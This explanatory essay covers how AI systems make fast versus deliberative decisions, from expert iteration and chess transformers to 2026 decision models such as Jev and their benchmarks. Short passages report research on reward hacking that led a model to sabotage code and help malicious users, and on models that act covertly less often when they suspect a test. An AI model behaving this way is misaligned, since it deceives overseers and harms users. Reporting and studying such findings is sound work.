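Designers can get better feedback in games, where exact rules let a program work out which moves are good. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) used such feedback in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* to train a fast policy from slow deliberation. In their method, called expert iteration, the "expert" is a tree search and the "apprentice" is a neural network.

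The apprentice first plays games against itself to produce a set of positions. The expert then searches from each position to find a better move than the apprentice would have chosen. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's results in a single pass. This apprentice then guides the expert's search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their search ran 10,000 simulated games per move, and they compared two ways of imitating it. The apprentice could copy only the move the search finally chose, or it could match the share of simulations that the search spent on each move, by minimising

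loss = − sum over all moves of (share of simulations) × ln(apprentice's probability)

Suppose the search spends 51% of its simulations on move A, 48% on B and 1% on C, and so plays A. One apprentice gives B a probability of 0.9, A 0.09 and C 0.01. Another gives C 0.9, A 0.09 and B 0.01. If the loss counts only the chosen move, it is 2.41 for both. If it counts each move's share of the simulations, it is 1.32 for the first and 3.44 for the second, because B was nearly as good as A and C was a blunder.

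Both kinds of apprentice in the experiment mispredicted the search's move about 47% of the time, but the one that learned from shares was about 50 Elo points stronger because its mistakes were less serious. After training on 300,000 more positions from its own play, it won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated, so one pass through a network could replace 10,000 simulations with no loss of strength.

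Anthony and colleagues then put the network back into the search, and the combination won 97% of games against the original. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, as following the same cycle.

When an apprentice is trained this way, the search corrects many of its earlier choices, but nothing checks the move it is making now. That move deserves trust to the extent that the current position resembles the training positions and the search chose well in them.

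### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind took imitation much further in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They collected 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish score every legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion scores, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. A network trained to predict these scores solved 95.4% of its test puzzles. Memory can't explain its success, because almost every new game soon reaches a position that no one has played before, and only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training.

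The network was still weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament between programs, the network had an Elo rating of 2,299, and Stockfish, given the same thinking time as when it produced the training scores, had 2,711. A player 412 points behind can expect about 9% of the available points. The network's rating of 2,895 came from games against people, and its rating against other programs on the same website was also 2,299.

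One weakness came from how the training data scored forced checkmates. Whenever Stockfish found one, the researchers recorded a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate was two moves away or twenty, so training gave the network no basis for preferring the shorter one. In a winning position, it sometimes chose aimlessly among moves it rated equally, and could fail to win. To prevent this, the researchers added a check that let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves if the network rated them all above 99% and Stockfish agreed. So even in a perfectly regular game with billions of examples, the fast response needed help where the training signal was poor.

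Later networks did better, and in some positions a fast evaluation may be more accurate than search. In a chess "fortress", the weaker side builds a defence that the stronger side cannot break, but a search program may keep scoring the position as a win because no line it examines proves otherwise. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which its network finds the only drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw.

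By 2026, Leela Chess Zero's BT4 network was reported to play at grandmaster level without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) adds a small test in which BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2,100, well below grandmaster level. The strongest chess programs still search, but slow thinking doesn't always beat a trained response. BT4 plays better in a single pass than language models do after reasoning at length in words. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), no known language model had reached competition-level chess through such reasoning as of April 2026.

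### From written reasoning to a direct answer

Language models can also learn from their own deliberation. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024) had a model answer each question several times, using extra steps such as first rephrasing the question. They kept the questions on which the answers mostly agreed, then trained the model to give the final answer immediately.

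In one task, the model had to join the last letters of two names, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The original model's direct answers were right 30% of the time, and the best rephrasing method reached 44.5%. After training, direct answers were right 98% of the time.

The pupil did much better than the teacher, and Kahneman and Klein describe something similar in people. In a 1970 study, Goldberg fitted a separate simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they left out the clinicians' inconsistency. Filtering answers by agreement can also remove inconsistency, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

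The method failed on school mathematics, where the model couldn't learn to skip its working, but a more gradual approach can succeed on some arithmetic. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained a small model to write out its steps, then removed the steps a few at a time as training continued. The model eventually multiplied two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy and no written working, while ordinary training on the answers failed beyond four digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) later examined a model trained this way and found that it stored partial products internally and retrieved them when needed, so some of the deliberation had moved inside the network.

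### Training a model to reason about rules

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method that keeps the written reasoning and trains the model to use it well. Developers usually write safety policies for the people or models that rate answers, so the model being trained never sees the policies and has to infer them from the ratings. OpenAI instead taught its o1 models the text of the policies.

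The developers first gave a reasoning model a user's request and the relevant policy, and asked it to use the policy to work out a response. A second model, which also had the policy, scored the results, and the developers kept the best. They then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the first model on what remained, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason about them without being shown them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with the second model again scoring the answers. This time the second model didn't see the chain of thought, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might have taught the first model to write reasoning that hid its real reasons.

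When someone later uses a simple code to ask for help with a crime, the model can decode the request, recall the rule about that kind of crime, and refuse. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. It resisted them even better when it had more time to reason.

Much of the judgement here comes from training, but the model also reasons before it answers, so the results don't show that its fast responses would be safe without that reasoning. The method still depends on a proxy, because a model judged the answers during training.

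### Unfamiliar situations

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) tested a network that was trained on Stockfish's choices and picks moves without searching ahead. The network almost always chose legal moves, even in positions very unlike those in its training, and it played good moves in unusual puzzles. However, it had learned strategy less thoroughly than the rules. In Chess960, which keeps the usual moves and shuffles the back row so that familiar openings are useless, it adapted to some extent but was clearly weaker than programs that search.

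Language models that reason without writing out their steps can have a narrower skill. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers Is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained small models to solve chained arithmetic problems in one step. Models that had seen the steps in a fixed order could solve new problems, but those that had seen them in varying orders often learned to combine the numbers directly, without working out what each letter stood for. This works for "b = a + 3", because the order of addition doesn't matter, but can fail for "b = 10 − a". A test made up mostly of additions would not have revealed the problem.

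Judgement about conduct can also depend on the setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned reward. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, which nobody had rewarded. Standard safety training on chat-like requests made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, which is consistent with Greene's condition of good data. The experiment deliberately made cheating likely, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary training has this result.

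The most encouraging evidence comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They used deliberative alignment to train models to reason about a short set of rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding a mistake. In more than 180 test environments that differed from those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

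But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers altered the reasoning to weaken this awareness, and rarer when they strengthened it. The low rates may therefore understate how often the trained models would act covertly in a situation that didn't look like a test.

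## How well do models built to answer without reasoning decide?

In September 2026 the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that chooses among listed options and can't write text. OpenAI and Microsoft released similar products within weeks, and developers published open versions. The makers offer these decision models for sorting customer messages, screening content and choosing an AI agent's next action. Independent researchers have since tested them on hundreds of thousands of single questions, and in games and simulated tasks where each choice affects the next.

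### A situation, a question and a list of answers

A request to Jev contains a "state", which is text or structured data describing a situation, and one or more questions about it. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the three question types. A "Choice" selects one of up to 255 options, a "Score" places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels, and a "Noul" gives the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. Jev answers each question independently, so one answer can't influence another.

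Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice." A Noul might return 0.9 for "The customer wants a refund". A Choice might put 0.85 on the billing department, 0.1 on shipping and 0.05 on technical support. A Score for urgency might put 0.3 on level 2 and 0.7 on level 3, for an average of 2.7. For a Choice with K options, Jev also calculates a confidence from the highest probability, p:

confidence = (K · p − 1) / (K − 1)

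In this example, the value is (3 × 0.85 − 1) / 2 = 0.775. It would be 0 if all options were equally probable and 1 if one option had all the probability. The calculation only rescales the top probability, so it adds no evidence about whether the answer is right.

The surrounding software decides what to do with the numbers. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* (2026), a program proceeds with a refund request only if Jev's answer has a confidence above 85%. Jev keeps no memory between requests, so the program must include all relevant information in each one.

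OpenAI's Decisions API offers the same three types of question and runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), OpenAI advises developers to include an option such as "other", because the model has to choose from the list even when nothing on it fits. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026) reports that Microsoft built Microsoft-Decision-1 by further training the open language model Qwen3.5-9B. So a decision model can be a language model adapted to score listed answers in one pass. Researchers use language models in much the same way when they measure the models' preferences from the probabilities of "A" and "B".

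The market soon became crowded. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* mentions two public rankings of decision models in which OpenAI's came eighth and fourteenth. Liquid AI's D1 Ultra and Base Lab's Elephant-1 led the rankings. Open decision models include the Decision-2.0 family and Cloudflare's Clef.

### Training for honest probabilities

TypeSafe calls its training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes the method's goal as calibration, which training on raters' preferences doesn't aim for.

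Roitman lists RLCD and "proper scoring rules" as ways to achieve calibration. Under a proper scoring rule, a model gets its best average score by reporting the true probability. One example is a penalty of (p − outcome)², where p is the probability the model reports and the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If statements of some kind are true 70% of the time, a model that always answers 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always answering 1, which overstates confidence, raises the average penalty to 0.3, and always answering 0.5, which understates it, raises the penalty to 0.25.

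Several of the makers' claims rest on their own tests. TypeSafe says Jev was up to 193.6 times faster and 444.6 times cheaper than the language models in its comparison. According to the Japanese trade site @IT's *ハルシネーション排除、最大200倍高速*, that evaluation used the average of two leading language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, as its reference. A high score on it shows agreement with those models, which may be wrong. Microsoft reports that its model came first in accuracy on 36 benchmarks, but nobody had independently verified this result when NDTV Profit's *Microsoft’s Decision-1 AI Model Claims 35x Faster Speed Than GPT-6 Sol* appeared.

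In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true in the narrow sense that it can't return anything outside its list of options. It can still assign a high probability to the wrong option, and Tom's Hardware notes that adversarial attacks can mislead it and that it can answer a question's literal wording instead of its meaning.

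One customer's test suggests that such a model suits the modest task of narrowing a list for a second model. The recruitment service Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates for each job and passes on the 2,000 highest-scoring. TypeSafe reports that Jev's shortlists contained 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for the language model it replaced. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but Jev cut the cost of this step by 88%.

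### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets, from film reviews to legal clauses. They wrote one template per dataset, tried it on 20 examples, and left it unchanged. The 346,009 requests cost less than $10. For comparison, they sent the same requests to two open language models with reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, and read the probability of each answer from a single forward pass.

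Jev was most accurate when a decision depended on the gist of a short text in a widely spoken language. It was right on 96.5% of film reviews in one set and 97.7% of the harder science questions. When choosing what a user wanted from 151 options, it was right 89.5% of the time. It scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets and higher than Gemma on all 37. Its probabilities on Choice questions were well calibrated, and its confidence was useful for deciding which answers to accept.

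A developer who relied on the usual cut-off of 0.5 for yes/no questions would underestimate how well Jev can tell cases apart. One test used 116 messages, some of which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. When one of these attacks was paired at random with a harmless message, Jev gave the attack the higher probability 98.2% of the time. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it caught only half of the attacks, with no false alarms. A lower cut-off would catch more. On a set of unfair contract terms, using 1,000 training examples to choose cut-offs raised a score based on missed cases and false alarms from 0.50 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

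Jev did worst on tasks with fine distinctions, unreliable labels or long reasoning. It was right on 57.9% of film reviews when rating approval on a five-point scale, and on 35.0% of short mystery stories. On a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy in mostly low-resource African languages was 64.0%. It scored only 0.204 on the same type of combined measure when judging whether clauses in German consumer contracts were void. The two language models also had trouble with low-resource languages, noisy labels and rating scales.

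Jev's good result on calculation questions remains unexplained. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it did better on questions that need calculation than on the rest, while both open models did worse on them. Yet TypeSafe advises developers to leave arithmetic to ordinary code. Further tests ruled out shallow memorisation, but Jev's training may still have included the questions with their answers. Nobody outside TypeSafe can check, because it hasn't published the training data.

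Jev then chose every action in five text-based environments. It completed 35% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, 42% of 90 text adventures and 21% of the missions in a simple grid world. In blackjack it made the best choice 90% of the time. In FrozenLake, where a player must cross a frozen grid to a goal while avoiding holes, Jev almost never moved away from the goal to get around a hole. It also often repeated actions that had just had no effect.

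Qwen completed 54.5% of the ALFWorld tasks and 51.1% of the text adventures, although Jev did better on most of the single decisions. Both models answered in one pass, so the lack of written reasoning can't explain the gap between them. In the grid world and FrozenLake, Qwen failed in much the same way as Jev.

### A larger comparison

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on 92,125 questions and 138 closed-loop environments, in which each action changes the situation the model faces next. It measured accuracy and the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared errors of all the probabilities in an answer, so lower is better. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, its score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 when the first is right and 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 when the second is right.

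The table gives results on the 78,362 questions that didn't concern an agent's actions, with the median time per request.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 73.0% | 0.343 | 228 ms |
| Jev | 72.6% | 0.349 | 321 ms |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70.9% | 0.369 | 304 ms |
| OpenAI Decisions API | 68.6% | 0.424 | 140 ms |

GPT-6 Luna, used as an ordinary language model, reached 71.2%. The best decision models therefore matched a fast language model in accuracy and gave better probabilities. They took about a quarter of the time, a much smaller speed advantage than in TypeSafe's comparison with slower frontier models. Jev's accuracy was 86.7% on safety and moderation but only 44.1% on forecasting.

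Reasoning still improved accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be switched off entirely, reached 81.1% at about 70 times the cost of a fast language model. Qwen3.8-27B rose to 75.6% when it could write a few hundred tokens per question, but its probabilities were less well calibrated than Jev's. A system that uses confidence to decide which answers to check could therefore make worse choices about what to check if it switched from Jev to the more accurate Qwen model.

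### Good steps and failed tasks

Chen and colleagues also tested models on single decisions taken from recordings of agents at work. Jev, Vega and the open language model Qwen3.5-9B all scored 67.8%. When models had to carry out whole tasks in the closed-loop environments, the best, the open language model Gemma-4-31B, succeeded 32.9% of the time. Four small decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. OpenAI's Decisions API did worse at these tasks than GPT-6 Luna, the language model it runs on.

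Success rates are low partly because the researchers made some tasks harder, for instance by allowing only twice the minimum number of moves. They did this when random choices succeeded in at least a fifth of attempts or when models nearly always succeeded. Errors also accumulate over a series of choices. A model that is right 67.8% of the time would complete only about 2% of tasks that need ten correct choices in a row, if its errors were independent and it could never recover.

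But this doesn't explain why models with similar accuracy on single decisions fare so differently. A model tested on a recording is given a history it didn't create, whereas in a closed loop its mistakes lead to new situations that it may not be able to recover from. If an action changes nothing on the screen, a model that chooses from the screen alone gets the same input again and may repeat the action until its time runs out. An average over single steps also gives every step equal weight, although missing one essential step can make the rest worthless.

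Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *S1Arena-MM*, found a similar split with images, video and audio. They tested 33 open models on 51,060 questions and 102 game environments that the models played from screenshots. The best decision model was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the best general model on images, and within one point of it on video and audio. The four most accurate models on single video questions scored between 65.8% and 66.9%, but their average progress in BALROG, a set of games that includes mazes and dungeon exploration, ranged from 7.0% to 33.3%.

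The top three models in BALROG, which scored 22.0% to 33.3%, were all decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B. No other model scored above 9.7%, including Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning off. Training for decisions seems to have helped models act over many steps in these games, but general language models did best in *System1-Arena*, so developers need to test a model on the kind of task it will carry out.

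The same training improved probabilities more consistently than accuracy. Lin and colleagues compared 12 decision models with the general models they came from. On video questions, 10 of the 12 had better Brier scores, while changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.9 points to a gain of 5.6. Accuracy also depended on how much of a video a model processed. On questions about a short clip hidden in a long video, a model that sampled one frame per second scored 94.2%, and one that sampled 16 frames in total scored 42.2%.

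### Trick questions with the answers supplied

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, asked which decisions Jev gets wrong. They say a decision needs only "evaluation" if someone could judge the right option from the information in the request. It needs "simulation" if finding the right option requires a prediction that the request doesn't contain, such as what an opponent will do.

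Yang and colleagues began with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Its questions, including the bat-and-ball puzzle, tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. Yang and colleagues used 150 newer questions of the same type, which Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski published in 2023. In one, a pear and a fridge together cost $140, and the pear costs $100 more than the fridge. How much does the fridge cost? The tempting answer is $40, but the correct answer is $20.

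People and older language models had answered these questions in their own words. Jev chose from four listed answers.

| | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| Jev, with four options | 99% | 1% |

The multiple-choice format makes the task easier. Someone who answers freely has to produce $20, usually by setting up an equation or by noticing that $40 is wrong and trying again. Someone given the options $10, $20, $40 and $120 can just test each one. A $40 fridge means a $140 pear and a total of $180, while a $20 fridge means a $120 pear and the required total of $140. Random guessing would also be right a quarter of the time.

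The result shows that including a tempting answer among the options isn't enough to make Jev choose it. Nor does Jev simply avoid tempting answers, because it was right on 96% of altered versions in which the obvious answer was correct. But the table doesn't show that Jev is better at reflection than people. That comparison would require giving people the same four options, because Jev can't take the test in its original form. The questions have also been public since 2023, so Jev's training data may have included them.

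### Predicting an opponent

The next experiment used 210 small games between two players, Row and Column, who choose at the same time. Jev played Row and was told that Column was rational and fully informed. In the game below, the first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| Row's action | Column plays X | Column plays Y | Column plays Z | Row's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
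| B | 54, 21 | 2, 9 | 83, 34 | 46.3 |
| C | 86, 56 | 85, 0 | 62, 99 | 77.7 |

Row has a third action, A, which pays Row 12 and Column 94 if Column plays Z. Whatever Row does, Z pays Column the most, so a rational Column plays Z. Row then gets 12 from A, 83 from B and 62 from C, and should play B. But C has the highest average payoff, so it would be the best choice against an opponent who picked at random. Jev gave C a probability of 0.79 and B only 0.13. When the researchers added a sentence saying that Column would play Z, the probability of B rose to 0.96.

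Across all the games where the action with the highest average was wrong, Jev was right 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When the request included Column's move, it was right 98% of the time. Telling Jev to work out first which moves Column would never make was little help, since Jev has nowhere to write its working. In games where the action with the highest average was right, its accuracy was 77% to 93%, so a test made up mostly of such games would have hidden the problem.

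Yang and colleagues found that a simple formula described Jev's choices best:

P(action) ∝ e^(5.5 × average payoff / 100)

In the example, C's average is 31.3 points higher than B's, so the formula predicts odds of e^1.72, or about 5.6 to 1, in favour of C. Jev's probabilities gave odds of about 6 to 1. The formula doesn't describe how the network arrives at its probabilities, but it fits a player who ignores the opponent's interests.

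When the researchers asked Jev in a separate request only what Column would do, Jev was right 90% of the time in the misleading games. But its own choice of action was no better in games where it predicted Column's move correctly (32%) than in games where it didn't (35%). When a program put Jev's prediction into a second request, the accuracy of its choices rose from 33% to 94%. The second request treated the prediction as a fact and didn't check it, and when the prediction was wrong, Jev still chose the best reply to it in 24 of 26 cases.

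The 90% may overstate how well Jev understands an opponent. Jev mostly predicted the move with the highest average payoff for Column, which was correct in most of these games. In the 17 games where it wasn't, Jev predicted the right move only 55% of the time. Asking twice worked mainly because applying a crude rule once for each player is often good enough.

### The unwashed knife

The household tasks in ALFWorld show why such errors matter over a longer sequence of actions. In one task, "put a clean butterknife in drawer", Jev correctly picks up the knife. Of the 42 commands then available, it gives the highest probability, 0.60, to going to the drawer, even though it hasn't washed the knife. It makes the same choice when the knife is already clean, and in that case the choice is right.

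Yang and colleagues replayed successful games and tested Jev at each step. It was right 93% of the time when a command directly accomplished part of the task, such as taking or cleaning the knife, and 99% of the time when it first had to go to a place the task named. When it had to go somewhere the task didn't name, such as the sink, accuracy fell to 36%. In complete games, it succeeded in 58% of tasks that only required moving an object, 19% of those that required cleaning one, and 5% of those that required cooling one. One recurring kind of mistake can therefore cause many tasks to fail while barely lowering average accuracy over single steps.

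Here, asking Jev for the next goal in a separate request helped only with some wordings of the task. When the task said "clean some butterknife and put it in drawer", Jev always named cleaning as the next goal. Including that answer in the request for its next command raised the command's accuracy from 68% to 86%. With "put a clean butterknife in drawer", it named the right goal only 33% of the time and otherwise skipped to putting the object away. "Put some butterknife in drawer after cleaning it" also misled it, apparently because putting comes first in the sentence. So Jev sometimes failed to use a fact it could supply and sometimes failed to work out the fact at all.

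The researchers then used a program to look ahead. Before each decision, it ran every possible command in a copy of the game and added the results to the options. For example, the option "Go to sinkbasin 1" now included a note that cleaning the knife would become possible. Jev solved 116 of the 134 games (87%) with this information, up from 42 (31%) without it. A simple rule that picked the option sharing the most words with the task solved only 18 with the same information, so Jev's judgement of the predicted outcomes accounted for much of its success. As in Marsella and Gratch's model of appraisal, the fast evaluation process stayed the same but gave better results when it had a better description of the situation.

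Yang and colleagues liken Jev, used on its own, to model-free control. But they tested only one version of one model, and some chess networks look ahead in a single pass. Jev's failures may reflect what its training covered as much as the number of passes it makes.

### The cost of prediction

In a robot experiment that divided the work further, Jev had to make a simulated arm bring a box to a target. When Jev chose the force for each joint every 0.02 seconds, it succeeded in none of 20 attempts, and the arm's hand stayed farther from the boxes on average than when the forces were random. When it chose among skills such as "lift" and "close gripper", it succeeded in 9 of 20, compared with 8 for a controller the researchers had written for the task. With five new instructions, Jev succeeded in 22 of 40 attempts and the unchanged controller in 3.

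These figures are weaker evidence about prediction than the games are, because the skills also removed the need to control individual joints. The old controller couldn't respond to the new instructions, so Jev's advantage on them shows that it can follow instructions but doesn't show that it controls the arm better.

In ALFWorld, looking one command ahead took about 3 seconds, while Jev's decision took about 0.4 seconds. Looking two commands ahead with 42 options at each step would mean running up to 1,764 sequences. The lookahead also used an exact copy of the game, which an agent in a real kitchen wouldn't have. It would need a learned model to predict the results of its actions, or a slower reasoning model, and either could be wrong.

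## Are fast responses easier to steer than reasoned ones?

Nobody had tried to mislead Jev when it tried to put away an unwashed knife, but many websites have pages that somebody arranged to influence visitors. A nudge changes how options appear and makes people more likely to pick one of them, without removing the others or changing their prices. The Paderborn grocery shop preselects one product in each pair and labels one as having the highest customer satisfaction, and both are nudges.

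Dual-process theory predicts that preselection and the label work differently. Keeping a preselected product takes no thought, so researchers call preselection an automatic, or "Type 1", nudge. The label is a reflective, or "Type 2", nudge because it influences only people who read and consider it. If models behave as the theory describes, preselection should mainly steer those that answer in one pass, and the label those that reason.

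### Two nudges in the grocery shop

Kaltenpoth and colleagues did 600 runs each with Jev, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Liquid AI's d1: 200 on a neutral page, 200 with preselected products and 200 with labels. Earlier, Halimeh and colleagues had sent 3,600 agents through the shop, running on six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Half of the agents had reasoning off and half had it set high. The table shows how often each group chose the target, the product that the shop promoted in the runs with a nudge.

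| | No nudge | Preselected | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 47% | 99.9% | 82% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 49% | 97.5% | 75% |
| d1 | 48% | 99.4% | 96% |
| Language models, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, reasoning high | about 50% | 86% | 98% |

Each product was the target in half of the runs, so a model that always bought its favourites would score 50% in every column. Jev scored 99.9%, so preselection overrode almost any preference Jev had for particular products.

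Following a nudge isn't necessarily a mistake. The shopper asked for "preferred" products without saying what mattered, and customer satisfaction is a sensible basis for choosing between two similar packets of pasta. Preselection is a weaker basis, but keeping the preselected packet does little harm if the two are about equally good. The experiments measured how much the page could change a choice, not whether the shopper ended up worse off.

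### What more reasoning changed

High reasoning made the language models less likely to keep the preselected product (86% instead of 92%) but more likely to choose the labelled one (98% instead of 96%). The second change looks small because the rate was already close to 100%. Reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping a preselected product and multiplied the odds of choosing a labelled one by 1.7.

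Averaged over the two nudges, the agents chose the promoted product 94% of the time without reasoning and 92% of the time with it. Reasoning therefore did little to protect them overall, but it made them less susceptible to the default and more susceptible to the label. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that an agent can use reasoning to compare a preselected product with its alternative and overrule the default. When a product carries a label, the agent can cite the label as a reason to choose it. For example, an agent might write that the two coffees look much the same, so the one with more satisfied customers is the safer choice.

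But the two changes mostly occurred in different models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, so preselection no longer had a visible effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, reasoning raised acceptance of the labelled product from 91% to 99%, while the larger GPT-5.4 showed no such increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time with and without reasoning, so its score couldn't rise. In general, reasoning weakened preselection's effect in the larger models and strengthened the label's effect in the smaller ones. Halimeh and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern and treat it as tentative. A developer can't tell from the averages how reasoning will affect a particular model.

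The agents were also easier to steer than the people in the original shopping experiment. Among those people, enjoying effortful thinking made only a small and inconsistent difference.

### Why the two experiments don't settle the question

All three decision models responded more to preselection than to the label, while the language models responded more to the label. Kaltenpoth and colleagues see this as support for comparing decision models to System 1. But the language models responded more to the label even with reasoning off (96% versus 92%), so the lack of written reasoning can't by itself explain why the decision models responded more to preselection.

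The experiments also differed in ways that could affect the percentages. Kaltenpoth and colleagues adjusted the task wording and the software that connects a model to the browser, restarted any run that went beyond 60 actions, and used different models, which may behave differently because of their training. They decline to compare their figures directly with the earlier ones and plan to test both kinds of agent under identical conditions.

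*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison by keeping the underlying model the same. A short reasoning step restored most of the accuracy lost to false claims on a web page, but it increased response time from 0.3 to 1.9 seconds.

### The same options in a different order

Answer options have to appear in some order, and that order can steer a model even if nobody intended it to. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested two versions of Jev, twelve open models that imitate it, and six language models set to reason briefly. They used 1,700 exam questions, most at graduate level and the rest from law exams. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse, and in six random orders. For comparison, it also answered each question eight times in the original order.

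Changing the order of the options changed many of Jev 1.14's answers, even though its accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two percentage points between orders. Reversing the options made 113 of its right answers wrong and 120 of its wrong answers right, so the two changes almost cancelled out. In another 176 cases, it moved from one wrong answer to another. Of the 860 questions it first answered correctly, it got 239 (28%) wrong at least once across all eight orders, compared with about 9% when the order stayed the same.

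A developer who checks a model's stability by repeating the same request can't detect the effect of the order of the options, because the order never changes. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 0.31 and option D 0.30. If it computes the same numbers every time, it will choose C every time. But moving C to the end of the list might lower its probability to 0.29, and the model would then choose D.

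The imitations of Jev show how large the gap can be between repeating an answer and keeping it correct when the options are shuffled. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, gave the same answer all eight times to each of the 1,700 questions, but lost 23% of its right answers after the options were shuffled. The other eleven were almost as repeatable and lost between 30% and 64%.

Some language models kept their right answers more often than Jev when the order changed. Jev and the language models all answered the same 487 questions correctly in the original order. The two versions of Jev stayed right in all eight orders on about 85% of these questions, and four of the language models did so on 93% to 98%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did about as well as Jev, while GLM-5.3-Flash stayed right on only 70%. GLM's answers were unstable even without reordering, and it lost 42% of those that were initially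 right. The models differed in training and in how they received the questions, so the results don't show whether brief reasoning protected the better ones.

Jev was most sensitive to order on hard questions. In the hardest third of the graduate-level questions, changing the order made Jev miss more than half of those it had first answered correctly, though some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Taking the most common answer across the eight orders improved Jev's accuracy only modestly. On more than half of the law questions where Jev changed its answer, it never chose the right option in any order, so voting could not correct it.

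### Associations from training

Training can also steer a model's fast responses, by linking ideas that often occur together in text. Psychologists look for such links in people with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants use two keys to sort words or faces as quickly as they can. If someone sorts faster when "flower" and "pleasant" share a key than when "insect" and "pleasant" do, psychologists treat this as a sign that the person associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects. Researchers still dispute whether the test measures personal attitudes or patterns people have picked up from their surroundings.

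Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea for language models. They gave a model a list of words such as "office" and "wedding" and asked it to write "Ben" or "Julia" next to each. The score is

bias = (share of career words given to Ben) + (share of family words given to Julia) − 1

If a model gives Ben 80% of the career words and Julia 70% of the family words, it scores 0.5. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means the model gave every word to the stereotypical name.

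On a standard test of bias, GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't have enough information for 98% of the questions that left the answer open. Yet in one word-association trial it gave all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also found bias in the models' decisions, though it was weaker than in word associations. When asked to assign Ben and Julia to lead workshops on management and weddings, most models tended to give management to Ben.

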